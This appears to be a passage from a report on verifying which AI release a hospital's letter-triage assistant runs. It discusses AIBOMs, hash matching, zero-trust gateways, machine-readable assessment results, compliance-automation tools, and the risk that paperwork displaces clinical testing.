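The assessor can't test b904 without letters, so the hospital grants b904 a second, narrower permission. In a separate test zone, b904 may read past letters with the names removed, and its marks go only to the assessor. Suppose b904 does better than 7c1e overall but marks several letters as routine that 7c1e had marked urgent, all about women with unusual symptoms. The supplier corrects this and issues a third release, d25a, which the assessor also has to test. Once the assessor signs a result for d25a, the three hashes match and the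 hospital can switch to d25a.

Under the same rule, the gateway stops sending letters if the assessor withdraws its result after learning of a fault in the new base model. Nobody at the hospital has to look up which products use that model.

### Where the chain breaks today

The AIBOM, the hardware report and the certificate rarely identify a release in the same way. The AIBOM might give a hash of the weights, the hardware report a hash of the whole software image, and the certificate only a product name and version number, so a gateway can't tell that all three refer to one release. Radanliev and colleagues warn that mismatched identifiers can create false confidence in a component's history, and they recommend relying on hashes more than names. Hashes can be matched only if everyone hashes the same files in the same way. Formats are also a problem, because most of the related tools that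 *AIBoMGen* reviewed do not produce standard SPDX or CycloneDX files.

Assessors usually report their results in documents for people to read. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OSCAL, a machine-readable NIST format for security assessments of the cloud services that US agencies use. It adds 16 properties for AI, including the measure, the limit, the reason for that limit, and whether a failure should be logged, trigger a warning or stop the process.

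They tried this on a credit-scoring model with five checks. The data failed the check on age because one group's rate of favourable outcomes was 0.286 times another's, and the policy required more than 0.50. The software recorded the failure and opened a repair task. They also tried a case closer to the hospital's situation, using a model that outlines organs in CT scans and whose weights another developer had published. The software recorded the hash of the weights and produced 37 results broken down by patient group.

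Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have not tested the format on language models, and they say regulators or notified bodies would still have to recognise it. One of the researchers founded the company that develops the software. Structured results also still need careful checking. The paper gives the credit data's ratio for gender as 0.818 in one place, which passes the 0.80 minimum, and as 0.787 in another, which fails. A gateway that checked only the first figure would have let the model through.

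A supplier may also conceal which base model it uses. In March 2026, the coding-tool maker Cursor released a model without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this became known only after Kimi employees examined the model. If the hospital's supplier concealed a new base model in the same way, the changed hash would still block b904, but the hospital might mistake the release for routine retraining and require too little testing. Requiring full testing whenever the weights change without a verified explanation would be safer.

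Liability would also be unclear if d25a missed an urgent letter. The supplier could blame the base model's developer, who could cite the licence. The assessor could say its tests didn't cover that kind of letter, and all three could blame the consultant who accepted the mark. A clerical error in the assessment file could also cause the gateway to block a good release and delay patients. The contracts should state who may override the gateway and who answers for a wrong entry.

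### Three combined designs

On paper, Campbell's architecture covers most of the chain. It sets enforcement points and evidence requirements for data, the model supply chain, the training and deployment pipeline, and the running model. In the worked example, a fine-tuned Llama model answers questions from classified planning documents, and the log entry for each access decision includes the model's hash. An auditor could therefore check which model handled which request. An integrity score multiplies three checks, each worth 1 if the item matches its signed hash and 0 if not:

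score = weights × architecture × list of cryptographic components

One mismatch makes the score zero, so b904 would fail against the record for 7c1e. But the design is still a proposal, and it doesn't cover the model's accuracy, fairness or safety. The sample evidence record has fields for signatures, hardware reports and logs, but none for how well the model performs. The design links the inventory to access, but it would give an assessor information mainly about security.

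Radanliev and colleagues have working software for the inventory. It hashes the model, records the libraries loaded at runtime, checks them for known flaws, and ties a hash of each output to the AIBOM. They tested it on cancer-prediction work in a simulated research environment, where it caught about 91% of the flaws it should have found and analysts' time per check fell from 110 minutes to 41. They describe the tests as controlled and replay-based, so the savings in a busy hospital could be smaller. The software does not control which data a model receives or notify an assessor of changes. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, add software agents that judge whether a flaw is exploitable in a particular setting, but the agents issue VEX statements "rather than enforcement actions", so the hospital would have to build the gateway that acts on them.

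*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) automates the collection of compliance evidence. Its probes log in to a company's cloud accounts and monitoring tools with read-only access, check the settings, and record the results against several laws and standards. The paper reports one run, on a financial company's workspace with eight connected services. The run found a fine-tuned model in production that was missing from the company's register. Finding unregistered models is valuable because a hospital can't apply an access rule to a model it doesn't know it has.

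In Bandara and colleagues' design, "zero trust" refers to how the probes gain access, not to which models may read the company's data. The probes can check whether anyone has set up evaluations for a model, but not whether its answers are right. Bandara and colleagues also describe a module that attacks AI systems to test them, but they report no results from it.

### What the hospital could claim

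Even if the hospital combined the best parts of these designs, its evidence would be much stronger for some claims than for others.

| Claim about the assistant | Tool that supports it | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| It is built on the listed base model | AIBOM, with signed training records | Often the training records, and the base model's own data |
| It contains no known software flaws | SBOM and a flaw database | A comparable database for models |
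| The server is running the assessed release | Zero trust, with a hardware report | A hash that the supplier, hospital and assessor all use |
| Only that server receives the letters | Zero trust | Proof that no other route to the inbox exists |
| It met the limit for missed urgent letters in testing | Conformity assessment | A signed, machine-readable result, and a repeat by a second team |
| It sorts patients safely | None of the three alone | Clinical testing at this hospital, and monitoring in use |

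The last claim matters most to patients. A good score on past letters doesn't show how consultants will behave once they see the assistant's suggestions. They might stop reading routine letters closely, and then nobody would catch the assistant's mistakes. The hospital could first run the assistant for a few months without showing consultants its suggestions, while they mark every letter as usual and a second consultant reviews the disagreements. It could then introduce the suggestions in some clinics before others and compare how long urgent patients wait.

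Monitoring would have to cover what happens to patients as well as how their letters are marked. If a patient whose letter was marked routine arrives in the emergency department with a heart attack six weeks later, the hospital should trace the letter, the mark and the release that produced the mark. The logged hash makes the release easy to identify. Some harm will remain hidden because patients may go to a different hospital or die at home. Consultants should therefore keep checking a random sample of letters marked routine.

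### The case against combining them

Small suppliers would bear much of the cost. Campbell accepts that the architecture needs significant investment and that the tools are immature. Much of the cost is the same for a supplier with five customers as for one with 500. If this fixed part came to €100,000 a year, the small supplier would have to recover €20,000 from each hospital and the large one €200, so some good products might never reach the market.

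Automation would reduce the work, since a supplier that records hashes and test results during training doesn't have to reconstruct them later. Bandara and colleagues estimate that a conventional security audit takes more than 100 hours of manual work. Campbell's lowest tier also requires much less: a signed model, a basic parts list, access logs and a written record of provenance. The hospital could accept that tier for a tool that drafts letters about parking and require the full chain for one that sorts heart patients. Neither automation nor tiering reduces the cost of clinical testing, which several hospitals would probably have to share.

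A joint system also collects sensitive information in one place. In the AI Trust OS run, the evidence store recorded a publicly accessible, unencrypted storage bucket and a login policy that left 91% of users without a second authentication step. An attacker who could read such records for many companies would know where to break in. Bandara and colleagues separate customers' records, encrypt the credentials and use read-only access. These measures limit what an intruder could change, but an intruder who got past the separation could still read the recorded weaknesses.

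The hospital's chain can work without a central store. The gateway needs only the hashes, the assessor's signed result and its expiry date. The supplier can keep its full AIBOM and answer questions from it, and the hospital can keep its own list of unpatched flaws. Schnabl and colleagues' public log similarly holds hashes and scores, but not the weights or test questions. After an accident, however, investigators would have to gather evidence from several organisations.

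The most serious objection is that compliance work could displace testing. When OMB dropped the federal software security form, it said the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Automation could make this worse, because settings are much easier to check than medical judgements. AI Trust OS gave its test company 61 points out of 100 and predicted a score of 84 if the company fixed four critical problems. All four concerned storage, logins or personal data in logs, so the company could have reached 84 without anyone testing whether its models gave correct answers. The software's document-writing component is also designed to use only checks that passed, although in the test run it received the failures too.

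A supplier can complete a form describing good practice without testing anything, so the form is no substitute for an access rule that depends on a test result. The hospital should therefore choose and pay for the clinical tests before it buys software to manage the evidence. It should also set the gateway to treat a missing test as a failure, so that a supplier with no clinical results receives no letters, even if its paperwork is perfect.
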